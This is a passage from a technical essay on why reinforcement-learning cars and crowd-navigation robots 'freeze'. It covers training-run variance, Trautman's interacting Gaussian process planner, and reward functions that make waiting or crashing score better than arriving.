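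Cao and Yun suggest that the increase at the intersection may be due to wrecks that sometimes blocked the way, and they published an image of an attention car stuck behind one. They didn't count the blocked episodes, and they say the cause of the increase is unclear.

If wrecks alone explain the 19-point increase, a wreck must have blocked the attention car in at least 19 of every 100 trips. That would be a lot of wrecks for a 13-second drive, though perhaps not impossible in a simulator whose other cars often fail to avoid each other. Wrecks probably explain some of the increase, and yielding in heavy traffic some of the rest. A count of the episodes in which a wreck blocked the car would have shown how much of the increase wrecks could explain.

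Leng and colleagues provide indirect support for the blocked-path explanation. They used the same simulator but changed the other drivers' rules to make them collide less, and none of their methods froze in more than 2.6% of trips. They also allowed 25 seconds per trip, used different rewards and let the car steer itself, so the low freezing rates can't be attributed to the traffic change alone.

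### What five training runs can show

The spread of Cao and Yun's results reveals something about the individual networks, which they don't report separately. Even if all five DQN networks froze at exactly the same underlying rate at the roundabout, their 100-episode trials would differ by chance. For a rate of 51%, the standard deviation between trials should be

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The published standard deviation is 10.33 points. Chance in the test episodes therefore explains only about a quarter of the variance, and the likeliest source of the rest is that the five networks really did differ. Subtracting the variances gives the size of the difference:

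√(10.33² − 5.00²) ≈ 9 points

Five networks with freezing rates of about 38%, 45%, 51%, 58% and 64% would produce roughly this result. Only random factors in training, such as the network's initial values and the traffic it encountered, should have differed between them.

The attention network with queries from all vehicles froze in an average of 6.17% of its roundabout trips, with a standard deviation of 9.93 percentage points across five training runs. By the same calculation, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The wider spread is hard to explain unless one run produced a network that froze in about a quarter of its trips, while the other four networks rarely froze. The average is therefore probably not close to the rate of any of the five, and a developer who trained this network only once could have ended up with the one that froze often.

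At the intersection, chance accounts for most of the spread in the results for networks without attention. Chance alone would give A2C's collision rate a standard deviation of 4.8 points, close to the published 5.1. All five A2C networks seem to have ended up with nearly the same behaviour, which fits the suspicion that they had learned to drive through regardless of other traffic.

DQN's freezing rate at the roundabout averaged 51% over five runs, with an uncertainty of about 12 points either way because the networks varied so much. That is too imprecise to show whether DQN freezes more than A2C (46%), but DQN clearly freezes more than PPO (5%) and the attention network (3%). The rise in freezing at the intersection is also much too large to be due to chance across five runs. For comparison, Leurent and Mercat trained with 120 random seeds, although each run lasted only 4,000 episodes.

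All five networks learned from the same rewards, met the same kind of simulated driver and had the same 13 seconds. More runs with this setup would narrow these margins but would not show whether the result depends on the setup. Finding out whether DQN generally freezes at roundabouts would require experiments that change those conditions.

### Later experiments

No exact replication of Cao and Yun's experiment appears to have been published. In the closest study, *Integrated Intention Prediction and Decision-Making with Spectrum Attention Net* (2024), Zhou, Meng and colleagues trained the same three algorithms in the same simulator as baselines for their own method. They don't report freezing, but they do report "safety", the share of 100 trials without a collision with a vehicle or the road boundary, and the share that succeeded. Subtracting the success rate from safety gives the share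 of trials that neither crashed nor finished, which is close to what Cao and Yun call freezing.

| Method | Roundabout, Cao and Yun | Roundabout, Zhou and colleagues | Intersection, Cao and Yun | Intersection, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 51.31% | 4% | 13.89% | 5% |
| A2C | 46.45% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| PPO | 5.11% | 3% | 0% | 3% |

DQN's high freezing rate at the roundabout did not recur in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where it was 4% rather than 51%, a difference far larger than chance would explain, even with 100 trials. Their DQN car more often failed by crashing, in 35% of trials. Among trips that didn't freeze, it crashed 36% of the time, close to the 30% in the earlier study, so DQN judged gaps poorly in both experiments.

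This may be because Zhou and colleagues penalized cars for running out of time at the roundabout, to stop them from circling endlessly, and Cao and Yun did not. The traffic also differed, with eight other cars in the later study. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the penalty is only a likely cause.

In both studies, PPO left few trips unfinished at the roundabout, while A2C left noticeably more. A2C was also slow when it finished, scoring 54% on Zhou and colleagues' measure of how quickly a car completes the task, compared with 82% for PPO and 88% for DQN. DQN had the most unfinished trips at the intersection in both studies, but a difference between five and two trials in a hundred could easily be chance. At a second intersection with two lanes in each direction, DQN left 7% of trips unfinished, compared with 4% for A2C and 1% for PPO.

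Zhou and colleagues' method combines PPO with a network that predicts other drivers' intentions. At the single-lane intersection, it raised safety from PPO's 71% to 91% and success from 68% to 88%, while the share of unfinished trips stayed at 3%. A method can therefore reduce crashes without freezing more cars, although at Cao and Yun's intersection, attention reduced crashes but froze more cars.

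Among later studies, the one by Leng and colleagues most clearly adopted the freezing rate as a metric. Across left turns, right turns and straight crossings, every method they tested had a freezing rate between 0 and 2.6%, and adding attention lowered it further. Their PPO car never froze on the left turn, but it crashed in 31% of attempts. Cao and Yun's intersection experiment also found bad driving alongside a freezing rate of zero.

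Farama recommends the newer version of the roundabout task, but repeating the 2022 experiment on it would change how the other cars react to traffic.

Other studies of the same kind of junction leave freezing out of their results or include it only as part of another measure. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout*, tested PPO and two related algorithms in 50 drives each at the simulator's roundabout, but they report no arrival or timeout rate. Their collision score, where higher is better, is 1 minus a thousand times the number of collisions per time step. Freezing would therefore improve a car's safety score. Two collisions in 5,000 steps give 0.6, but if the cars then stand still for another 3,000 steps, the score rises to 0.75.

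Freezing was probably uncommon in those tests. Yuan and colleagues included a reward for speed, partly to discourage standing still, and all three algorithms scored at least 0.88 for efficiency. If that score is the ratio of speed to speed limit they used in training, the cars can't have been stationary for more than about an eighth of the time.

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) studies several learning cars that cross together. It counts an episode as a failure if the cars haven't all crossed within 50 steps, and it defines the collision rate as 100% minus the success rate. The reported collision rate would therefore include any group that froze without crashing.

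Xie and Liu count only real collisions. Their DQN car crashed in 79 of 20,000 test drives, or 0.4%, compared with 57% at Cao and Yun's intersection. The task was much easier, since the other cars held a constant speed in four fixed layouts and the program treated every vehicle as a point. Xie and Liu give no timeout rate, so we can't tell how many of the other 99.6% got across. They do report how far each method fell short of a near-ideal reward, and for DQN the shortfall grew from 7 to 35 points as the number of cars in its path rose from one to four. Either waiting too long or driving too close to other cars would produce such a shortfall.

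In *Act Better by Timing* (2024), which also covers an intersection and a roundabout, the part of the system that froze was the conventional planner, which generated candidate paths and stopped for long periods when none was feasible. It had particular trouble at the roundabout, where curved lanes and frequent merging made it harder to predict where other cars would go. Combining the planner with reinforcement learning reduced these stops. In one scenario, the complete system was 25.4% more efficient than the planner alone, with a 1.8% loss in safety.

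## Predictions of other road users that leave no safe move

The planner in *Act Better by Timing* stopped when none of its candidate paths was feasible. This is freezing in the original sense, which Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010 for robots moving through crowds. Trautman developed the argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) and tested it in a university cafeteria.

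These robots predict where each person will walk and then search for a path that avoids everyone, rather than learning from rewards. If the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour, although a usable path typically exists. Trautman counts the detours as part of the problem, so the term's original meaning is wider than the one used for cars.

### How growing uncertainty closes a gap

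A simple predictor assumes that people keep walking at their current speed and direction, apart from small random changes. Those changes add up, so the region where a person might be grows as the prediction extends further ahead.

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot, with 2.4 metres of clear floor between them. The robot is half a metre wide. To allow for a sidestep, the planner adds a margin next to each person, which grows by 0.4 metres for every second of prediction. After t seconds, the width that still looks free is

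free width = 2.4 − 2 × 0.4t

This leaves a predicted gap of 1.6 metres one second ahead, 0.8 metres two seconds ahead and none three seconds ahead. If the robot would meet the two people in three seconds, the planner finds no path between them, even if they both walk straight on and the actual gap stays 2.4 metres wide.

With only two people, waiting solves the problem. Once they are a second away, the prediction covers less time and the gap looks 1.6 metres wide again. In a crowd, more people are coming up behind them, so the space beyond the gap looks blocked.

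Many researchers therefore tried to shrink the uncertainty. Some built better models of individual walkers. Others fixed the margin at the level of sensor error, reasoning that the robot would soon get new measurements and replan. In the example, a constant margin of 0.2 metres would leave 2 metres free, however far ahead the robot planned.

### Why perfect predictions can still leave no path

Trautman argues that smaller margins help only up to a certain crowd density. Suppose the two people now walk shoulder to shoulder, with 0.3 metres between them, and the planner predicts their paths exactly. The robot still doesn't fit between them and has to go around, which is impossible if people fill the width of the room.

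The general argument starts from the expected cost of a path:

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df₁ … dfₙ

Here f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people, and z is everything the robot has observed. The cost c combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions, and p is the probability of the people's paths. With perfect knowledge, all the probability is on the people's true paths, so J is the cost of routing the robot around n fixed paths. The floor area stays the same as n grows, so even the best path has a higher cost. Uncertainty raises the cost further by spreading the people's predicted positions over more of the floor.

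This argument depends on the people's paths staying the same whatever the robot does. A planner that also knew how people would respond to the robot could find a way through. Pedestrians adjust to each other all the time. If the two people each moved 0.2 metres aside, the 0.3-metre gap between them would become 0.7 metres.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is a model called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, here the paths someone might walk. The model has one for the robot and one for each person, and it multiplies them together with an interaction term, ψ:

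p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f_R | z_R) p(f₁ | z₁) … p(fₙ | zₙ)

Z scales the total probability to 1. The separate terms describe where the robot and each person would go if they were alone. The interaction term makes a combination of paths unlikely if it brings any two of them too close together. For every pair and every moment, it contributes a factor of

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

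where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two positions coincide, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h.

For the two people walking shoulder to shoulder, the interaction term gives a very low score to the robot going straight while they stay on course. A wide detour avoids them but is unlikely for a robot heading straight for its goal. The combination in which the robot goes straight and both people step slightly aside scores well because small sidesteps are common and nobody gets too close.

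The program draws many such combinations, weights them by ψ and looks for the most probable one. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination and repeats the calculation about ten times a second. A "multiple goal" version also accounts for where each person may be heading, such as the pizza counter.

### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman tested these planners at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to cross six metres of floor at no more than 0.3 metres per second, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. There were 488 runs:

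- 126 with a noncooperative planner, which predicted people's paths but not their reactions
- 89 with the basic interacting model
- 108 with the multiple-goal version
- 80 with a reactive planner, which looked only half a second ahead
- 85 with people steering the robot by remote control

Trautman, who invented the method, also judged its safety by monitoring the robot and stopping it when a collision seemed imminent. Stopped runs counted as unsafe, and they made up 63% of runs with the noncooperative planner, 28% with the basic interacting model and 19% with the multiple-goal version.

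The noncooperative planner also faced dense crowds more often. Trautman groups the runs by crowd density, and 46% of the noncooperative planner's runs fall in the four densest groups, compared with 19% for the multiple-goal version. With the noncooperative planner's mix of densities, the multiple-goal version's unsafe rate would have been about 32% instead of 19%. On that basis, modelling cooperation halved the unsafe runs, still a large effect but smaller than the published threefold difference.

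*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports that the multiple-goal version performed comparably with human operators near 1 person per square metre. The 2015 journal version, which has the same title, lowers that density to 0.8. The lower figure fits the safety results better, since all five multiple-goal runs in the two densest groups were unsafe. The human operators never needed an emergency stop, so the two were similar in crossing time rather than safety.

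The noncooperative robot often failed by creeping along the walls. The reactive robot behaved more like a frozen car. It moved only in a straight line and, like a car at the simulated intersection, controlled only its speed. It chose the highest speed at which the estimated collision risk stayed below 30%, or stopped if no speed qualified. In dense crowds it hardly moved until people cleared, and it completed no runs at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. It froze even though it forecast only half a second ahead, so freezing doesn't require the long forecasts in which uncertainty grows so large.

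### Learned policies in crowds

In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used a policy trained with PPO to avoid people. It turned a laser scan, the robot's speed and the position of its next goal into a motion command without predicting anyone's path. They counted a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for 10 seconds. In simulation, a conventional planner froze in 65% of runs in a corridor, 82% in a supermarket and 84% in an airport. The learned policy froze in 17%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

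The learned policy reduced freezing, but by less than this drop suggests, because the robot often got lost before it could freeze. The crowd hid the landmarks the robot used to locate itself, and with the learned policy it got lost in 63% to 86% of runs. Among the remaining runs, it froze in 46%, 71% and 17%, compared with more than 95% for the conventional planner. When Fan and colleagues gave the robot a way to find its position again, it reached its goal in 61% to 68% of runs and froze in 3% to 28%.

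*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) added explicit prediction to a learned policy. The paper defines freezing as a situation in which pedestrians stand so close to the robot and to each other that it cannot move forward without coming closer to them than the minimum distance it must keep. Its program identifies pedestrians who could create this situation, predicts where they will be shortly and draws a zone around those positions. It then turns the robot away from the zone, by a small angle and behind the nearest pedestrian where possible.

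Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report that Frozone cut freezing by more than 80%, but they measured freezing rates only in tests with one pedestrian. In the hardest test, the pedestrian walked towards the robot from 3 metres away and stopped in front of it. The robot froze every time with three earlier methods and never with Frozone. The crowd tests measured success, time and speed. In crowds denser than 1 person per square metre, the program switches Frozone off and relies on the learned policy alone. Frozone isn't designed to rely on people making room, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't eliminate freezing unless pedestrians cooperate.

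Recent papers still repeat the original diagnosis. *TASC* (2026), for example, attributes freezing in dense crowds to planners that don't model how people make room. But newer results suggest that a robot can avoid most freezing without an explicit model of cooperation.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a PPO policy among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre space and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. The robot was nearly stationary for less than 1% of the time at every density. With 21 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs. ORCA is a conventional method that calculates which velocities avoid a collision if both sides do half the avoiding. It succeeded in 75% of runs and froze more often, because in a tight crowd there may be no such velocity. The learned policy may still rely on cooperation, since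 it can learn whatever reactions the simulated pedestrians show during training.

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced freezing with a learned policy that chooses a group of pedestrians going the robot's way and follows them. They tested it with simulated pedestrians who reacted to the robot and with replayed recordings of pedestrians, who could not react. A robot can therefore get through some crowds by using space people have already made for each other.

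### The danger of expecting others to yield

A robot that avoids freezing by predicting that people will step aside may hit someone who doesn't. Trautman raises this objection to one kind of interaction model, which predicts how people will respond to a path the robot has already chosen. Such a model can treat the crowd as if the robot controlled it, and Trautman calls the result obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

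He replies that the joint model gives neither side priority. The robot begins by expecting some cooperation, but if someone keeps coming, the observations gradually outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around the person. This answer is good if the robot has time to change its plan. The cafeteria robot could stop from full speed in about half a second, rolling less than 15 centimetres.

Simulations can make a policy look safer than it is if the simulated people give way too easily. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, tested a reinforcement-learning policy that had no collisions in its original simulated study. On recordings of a real crowd, 17% of its runs were unsafe. They attribute this to overly flexible simulated people, but recorded people have the opposite flaw because they can't react to the robot at all. *Diffusion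 Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a simulator whose people ignore the robot, so it can't push its way through. But its crowd, with 20 people on 144 square metres, is only a quarter as dense as the one in which the reactive robot failed.

The newest work mostly replaces Trautman's hand-written interaction term with models learned from data. Distelzweig et al. (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, distinguish marginal predictors, which forecast each road user separately, from joint predictors, which forecast all of them together and so can represent one driver's influence on another. *JPPD* (2026) also generates the robot's own path along with everyone else's. When the robot and another agent compete for the same gap, the robot may yield in one generated future and go first in another, and the program chooses between complete futures.

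Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, tested the objection in simulated road traffic. Their planner tries out many plans for the car and uses a learned traffic model to generate several ways other drivers might respond to each. It favours plans that make the other drivers' intentions clearer, such as edging forward to see whether someone slows down. They compared it with four simpler planners built from the same components, using simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. In the table, a deadlock means that the car and the other drivers fail to settle who should go.

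| Planner | Merge from a ramp: collisions | Merge from a ramp: time | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reactions to the car | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |
| Predicts reactions to its previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
| Predicts only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
| Predicts several reactions with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |
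| Predicts several reactions and updates their probabilities | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |

On the ramp, ignoring other cars' reactions made the car slow, and the three planners that predicted reactions more crudely merged faster but crashed more. Mustafa and colleagues attribute those crashes to overconfident predictions that the approaching car would yield, which supports the objection. The full planner avoided crashes without becoming slow, which supports Trautman's reply. But each scenario had only 20 runs, so a single run accounts for 5% of the results.

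The left-turn results give weaker support for the theory that ignoring other road users' reactions causes freezing. The planner that ignored reactions deadlocked in three runs, while the planners that predicted them more crudely than the full planner deadlocked in two, four and six. Predicting reactions is evidently not enough by itself to prevent deadlock, and the full planner could have deadlocked only once by chance.

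### From crowds to junctions

A robot in a crowded cafeteria can usually try another way around, but a car entering a roundabout has only one path into the junction and must wait if its planner rejects that path. The car can't use Frozone's solution of turning away from the area where it might get stuck. In this respect, literal freezing is more likely on a road than in a cafeteria.

Right of way also makes cooperation unequal. Trautman's interaction term treats everyone alike, which suits two pedestrians who each move aside slightly. Circulating drivers have priority over a waiting car and would have to brake to let it in. Some do, but the rules don't require it, so a planner that assumes equal cooperation would be wrong. Priority rules do, however, make drivers easier to predict than diners in a cafeteria.

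Higher speeds leave less time to correct a wrong prediction. A car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 4 metres in the half-second that the cafeteria robot needed to stop. Edging forward from the line is safer than pulling into the gap, because the car can still stop before it enters another vehicle's path.

Uncertainty about timing can close a gap between cars, much as uncertainty about sidesteps closed the gap between the two pedestrians. Suppose two cars are 30 and 60 metres from the entry, both moving at 8 metres per second. If they hold that speed, they pass 3.75 seconds apart. If the planner allows for any speed from 6 to 10 metres per second, the first car may pass as late as 5 seconds from now and the other as early as 6 seconds from now, so the planner can count on a gap of only one second.

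But if the cars do hold their speed, the second is still 30 metres away when the first passes, and it needs at least 3 seconds to arrive. A planner that keeps updating its forecast therefore recovers most of the gap. Uncertain timing can make a car miss gaps and start late, but it shouldn't keep the car at the line forever. Nor can uncertain timing explain why Cao and Yun's car stayed at an empty roundabout.

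Cao and Yun's policies had no explicit predictor. DQN estimates the value of each action rather than listing paths and rejecting the unsafe ones. A stationary car can always choose "faster", so the policy can't run out of paths as a planner can, but it can estimate that going is worth less than staying.

Those estimates already include other drivers' reactions, because they come from what happened in training after the car went or waited. Trautman's argument about fixed paths therefore doesn't apply directly to these policies.

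The analogy with crowd robots holds literally when a learned policy works with a planner or safety layer that can reject every move. It holds more loosely when the policy can't tell whether a circling car will exit, because it has to use one estimate for both cases. If the penalty for a collision is large enough, that estimate can favour waiting even when the car is about to leave. Leurent and Mercat's car set off once another car's turn became clear, which fits this explanation.

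If unclear intentions are a major cause of freezing, predicting them should reduce it. Predictions didn't reduce freezing in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but their PPO car already left so few trips unfinished that there was little room for improvement. A better test would add the same predictions to a policy that freezes often, such as Cao and Yun's DQN at the roundabout.

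## Rewards that make waiting the better choice

Some reward functions give more reward for standing still than for moving, so a car trained on them can freeze even if its estimates are correct.

### How much crash risk is worth taking

Consider a car that has stopped at the entry and can either go or wait. Let S be its return if it goes and gets across, C its return if it goes and crashes, and W its return if it waits. If the probability of a crash is p, going is worth

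(1 − p)S + pC

on average. This is more than W when

p < (S − W) / (S − C)

The right-hand side is the highest crash risk at which going is still the better choice. If the designer raises the penalty for a crash or the reward for waiting, this limit falls and the car becomes more cautious.

At both the intersection and the roundabout, Cao and Yun give the car a reward of 1 for arriving. The penalty for a crash is 5 at the intersection and 1 at the roundabout. If waiting earns no reward, the car should go when the risk of a crash is below 1/6, or about 17%, at the intersection and below 1/2 at the roundabout.

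The car also earns a reward for each step at top speed, 1 at the intersection and 0.5 at the roundabout. Suppose it makes one decision per second and crosses in five seconds, the last four at top speed, and that any crash happens before it reaches top speed. A successful crossing then returns 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 at the intersection and 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3 at the roundabout. The thresholds rise to

intersection: 5 / (5 + 5) = 50%

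roundabout: 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

These thresholds apply to a choice between going now and never going. A waiting car can usually go later, in which case W includes the value of that chance. If the car at the roundabout expects a gap with a crash risk of only 5% a few seconds from now, waiting for it is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. The threshold for going now drops from 75% to 5%, so the car should let any riskier gap pass, as in ordinary yielding.

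At an empty roundabout, the crash risk is close to zero and waiting won't bring a better gap. Under the published rewards, going returns about 3 and waiting returns 0, so if a car stays there, its estimates of these returns are wrong.

### The printed rewards don't fit the results

With DQN, the cars froze in 14% of trips at the intersection and 51% at the roundabout. If these rewards explained freezing, the cars should have frozen more at the intersection, where the threshold is lower with or without the speed reward.

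Differences in traffic don't make the explanation fit the results. Among trips that didn't freeze, the three basic methods crashed in about two-thirds at the intersection and in 13% to 30% at the roundabout. The intersection was more dangerous and had a lower threshold, so if the explanation were right, agents should have waited more there.

A2C shows that the link was weak, because it never froze at the intersection even though it had no strong incentive to go. It arrived in 34.5% of trips and crashed in 65.5%. With the returns from the example, that averages 0.345 × 5 − 0.655 × 5, or about −1.6, while a car that stood at the line would get 0. A car that never brakes keeps a point or two of speed reward that a stopping car loses on the approach, so going and stopping may have earned about the same.

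The rewards also can't explain why DQN and A2C froze in about half their roundabout trips while PPO froze in 5%, since all three were trained with the same rewards. But the rewards the cars received in training may have differed from the published ones.

### A reward for standing still

The Farama Foundation's current roundabout code rescales each reward before the agent receives it. A crash becomes 0, driving at top speed becomes 1, and other values fall in proportion. With Cao and Yun's printed values, a reward r becomes

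(r + 1) / (0.5 + 1)

A stationary car has r = 0, so it gets about 0.67 every second. With the simulator's default speed reward of 0.2, it gets 0.83, only a sixth less than a car at top speed gets.

Farama's documentation justifies the rescaling by stating that "the optimal policy is invariant by scaling and shifting rewards". Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does leave the optimal policy unchanged, but adding a constant k to each reward can change it if the length of the episode depends on what the car does. Over T steps the constant adds kT to the return, and a crash that ends the episode makes T smaller. A positive constant therefore works as a survival bonus, which the car stops receiving when it crashes.

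Suppose the car is at the roundabout entry with ten seconds left. It can cross in five seconds, as before, or crash two seconds in. Its rescaled return is two-thirds of the sum of its original return and the number of steps.

| Outcome | Steps | Original return | Rescaled return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until time runs out | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Crashes | 2 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Arrives, which ends the episode | 5 | 3 | 5.33 |
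| Arrives and drives on at top speed | 10 | 5.5 | 10.33 |

If arrival ends the episode, even a risk-free crossing earns less reward than standing still, because the car loses five seconds of survival bonus. The best policy is then to freeze, even at an empty roundabout. If the car drives on until time runs out, crossing can still earn more reward than waiting, but rescaling the rewards lowers the acceptable crash risk from 85% to 38%.

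It is unconfirmed whether this happened in Cao and Yun's experiment. The guide in *DRL Self Awareness Safety* lists two changes to the roundabout task, an arrival reward and the 13-second limit. Turning off rescaling isn't listed, which suggests that any rescaling in their copy of the simulator stayed on. But the list is incomplete. An older copy of the simulator's documentation gives a speed reward of 0.2, and the list doesn't include raising it to the 0.5 that Cao and Yun reported.

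Neither the guide nor the paper states whether arrival ended the episode. The programmers may also have extended the scale to include the arrival reward, raising its top value from 0.5 to 1. A stationary car would then have received 0.5 per second.

Rescaling would help explain the difference between the junctions, since the simulator's intersection task leaves it off by default. But the idea that freezing was the best policy fits the results poorly. The attention car trained on the same roundabout task and arrived in 84% of its trips. If standing still had earned more reward than arriving, a car that learned well should have stood still, unless its training heavily discounted later rewards.

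The milder version, in which the car drives on after arriving, fits DQN better. The plain DQN car crashed in 30% of the trips in which it didn't freeze. At that risk, going returns 7.4 in the example and waiting returns 6.7, so a small error in the estimates could make waiting look better. At the attention car's 13% risk, going returns 9.1 and is clearly better.

A2C doesn't fit this explanation, because it froze in 46% of all trips even though it also crashed in only 13% of its unfrozen trips. The milder version also doesn't explain why a car would stand at an empty roundabout, where going would return 10.33. Rescaling could have made freezing more likely without being the whole cause. Training the same DQN with and without rescaling would show how much it affects freezing.

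### Bonuses, discounting and time penalties

A reward function can also include a survival bonus directly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the reward functions of ten published driving systems, mostly by writing to the researchers who built them. One system, by Toromanoff and colleagues, gives a reward of up to 1 per step for matching a desired speed. If that speed is 30 km/h, a stationary car receives 0.25 per step, at ten steps a second. The designers limited this reward by ending an episode when the car stops without an obstacle or a red light.

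Another of the ten systems gives a reward of 1 at every step, but its highway task never ends and has no collisions. Every policy collects the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best. MetaDrive, another driving simulator, avoids the problem by rewarding distance advanced and speed, so a car that stands still gets nothing.

Discounting can favor either waiting or going. In the roundabout example, a crash comes in the second step and arrival in the fifth. A discount factor of 0.8 reduces the arrival reward to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 and the crash penalty to 0.8. If those are the only rewards, the threshold falls from 50% to 34%, which makes the car more cautious.

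With a survival bonus, the same discounting can make crossing the better choice. In the table's example where arrival ends the episode, waiting still has a higher value than a safe crossing at a discount factor of 0.99 (6.4 versus 5.2). A factor of 0.8 reduces the value of waiting to 2.98 and that of a safe crossing to 3.30, so crossing becomes slightly better.

Short time steps can make discounting severe. One system in Knox and colleagues' survey uses a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a reward five seconds away counts for 0.5% of its value.

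A time penalty lowers W by making the car pay for waiting. In an intersection task from the survey, by Isele and colleagues, the car loses 0.01 every fifth of a second. It gains 1 for arriving and loses 10 for a crash. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a four-second crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for standing still until the 20-second limit. The acceptable crash risk is therefore

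(0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 17%

When something blocks the car's view of the intersection, the time limit is 60 seconds. Standing still until then incurs a total penalty of 3, and the threshold for acceptable risk rises to 35%. Tripling the time limit doubles the acceptable risk, although the designers didn't change the crash penalty.

If the time penalty is large enough, waiting loses more reward than crashing and the threshold exceeds 100%. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that meets a static obstacle it can't pass. The waiting penalties can add up to more than the crash penalty, and the car then scores better by driving into the obstacle.

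A time penalty can quickly make waiting as bad as crashing. A roundabout task by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, included in Knox and colleagues' survey, subtracts 0.1 from the reward every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting ten seconds behind an obstacle loses as much reward as hitting it. Wrecks sometimes block the road at Cao and Yun's intersection, so a time penalty meant to prevent freezing could have taught the car to ram them.

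Abouelazm and colleagues also found reward functions that penalise a speed of exactly zero. A car can avoid that penalty by creeping forward, which is little better than stopping at a junction.

### Comparing a parked car with a crash

Knox and colleagues tested the published rewards by comparing two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten systems, and the crash scored higher in seven of those.

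The table gives five of the nine, with undiscounted returns.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Intersection (Isele and colleagues) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (Chen and colleagues) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town route in the original CARLA study | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town route with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

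(For the crash among pedestrians, the paper prints −515.71. That doesn't match its own formula or the result it derives from this number, both of which require about −2,342.)

Crashing scores higher at the roundabout because of the speed reward. A car driving at 5 metres per second earns 5 points every tenth of a second, so the 10-point collision penalty cancels only 0.2 seconds of reward. By the time it crashes, the car has collected more than 600 points. On the town route with a motion planner, the parked car scores poorly mainly because it loses 16.67 points a second for missing its target speed.

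The two rewards that passed the test were the only two of the ten without reward shaping. Shaping adds extra rewards, such as for overtaking or staying in the middle of the lane, to guide the car towards good behaviour. It can speed up learning, but the extra rewards can also outweigh the outcomes the designers care about.

For the two that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. This rate is 83.5% for the intersection and 96.2% among pedestrians, so the maximum acceptable crash risk per trip is 16.5% at the intersection and 3.8% among pedestrians.

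They then converted the indifference points into the distance driven per crash:

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Here p is the success rate. The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip before the crash. The result is 0.11 km for the intersection and 1.02 km among pedestrians. A car could meet even the stricter threshold, 1.02 km, while crashing about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

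That comparison is a little unfair because the intersection route is only about 20 metres long and all of it is difficult, while human crash rates include long stretches of easy road. But a crash in one of every six crossings would still be unacceptable. One of the seven systems that failed the parked-car test was built for a racing game, and the researchers say it shouldn't have to meet real safety standards.

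A reward that fails this test doesn't necessarily produce a reckless car. In all nine systems, arriving scores higher than crashing, so the reward still favors crossing when the car can do it safely. Ranking crashing above parking matters when the car drives badly or something blocks its way.

These published rewards mostly erred by encouraging reckless driving, so they can't account for much freezing. Under the roundabout reward, for example, a car that stands still forgoes more than a thousand points, so it has probably failed to learn what the reward favours. But the ten papers date from 2017 to 2020, and newer rewards may be better balanced.

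A crash penalty that matched real safety standards would be far larger. Suppose arriving is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and the designer wants the car to go only if the crash risk is below 1 in 10,000. The penalty must then be 9,999. A half-trained car that crashes in 1% of its crossings would lose about 99 points per attempt on average, so waiting would be the better choice.

Knox and colleagues accept that a car that can't drive safely enough shouldn't drive. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, because a heavy penalty early in training can leave the car stuck in a habit of not moving.

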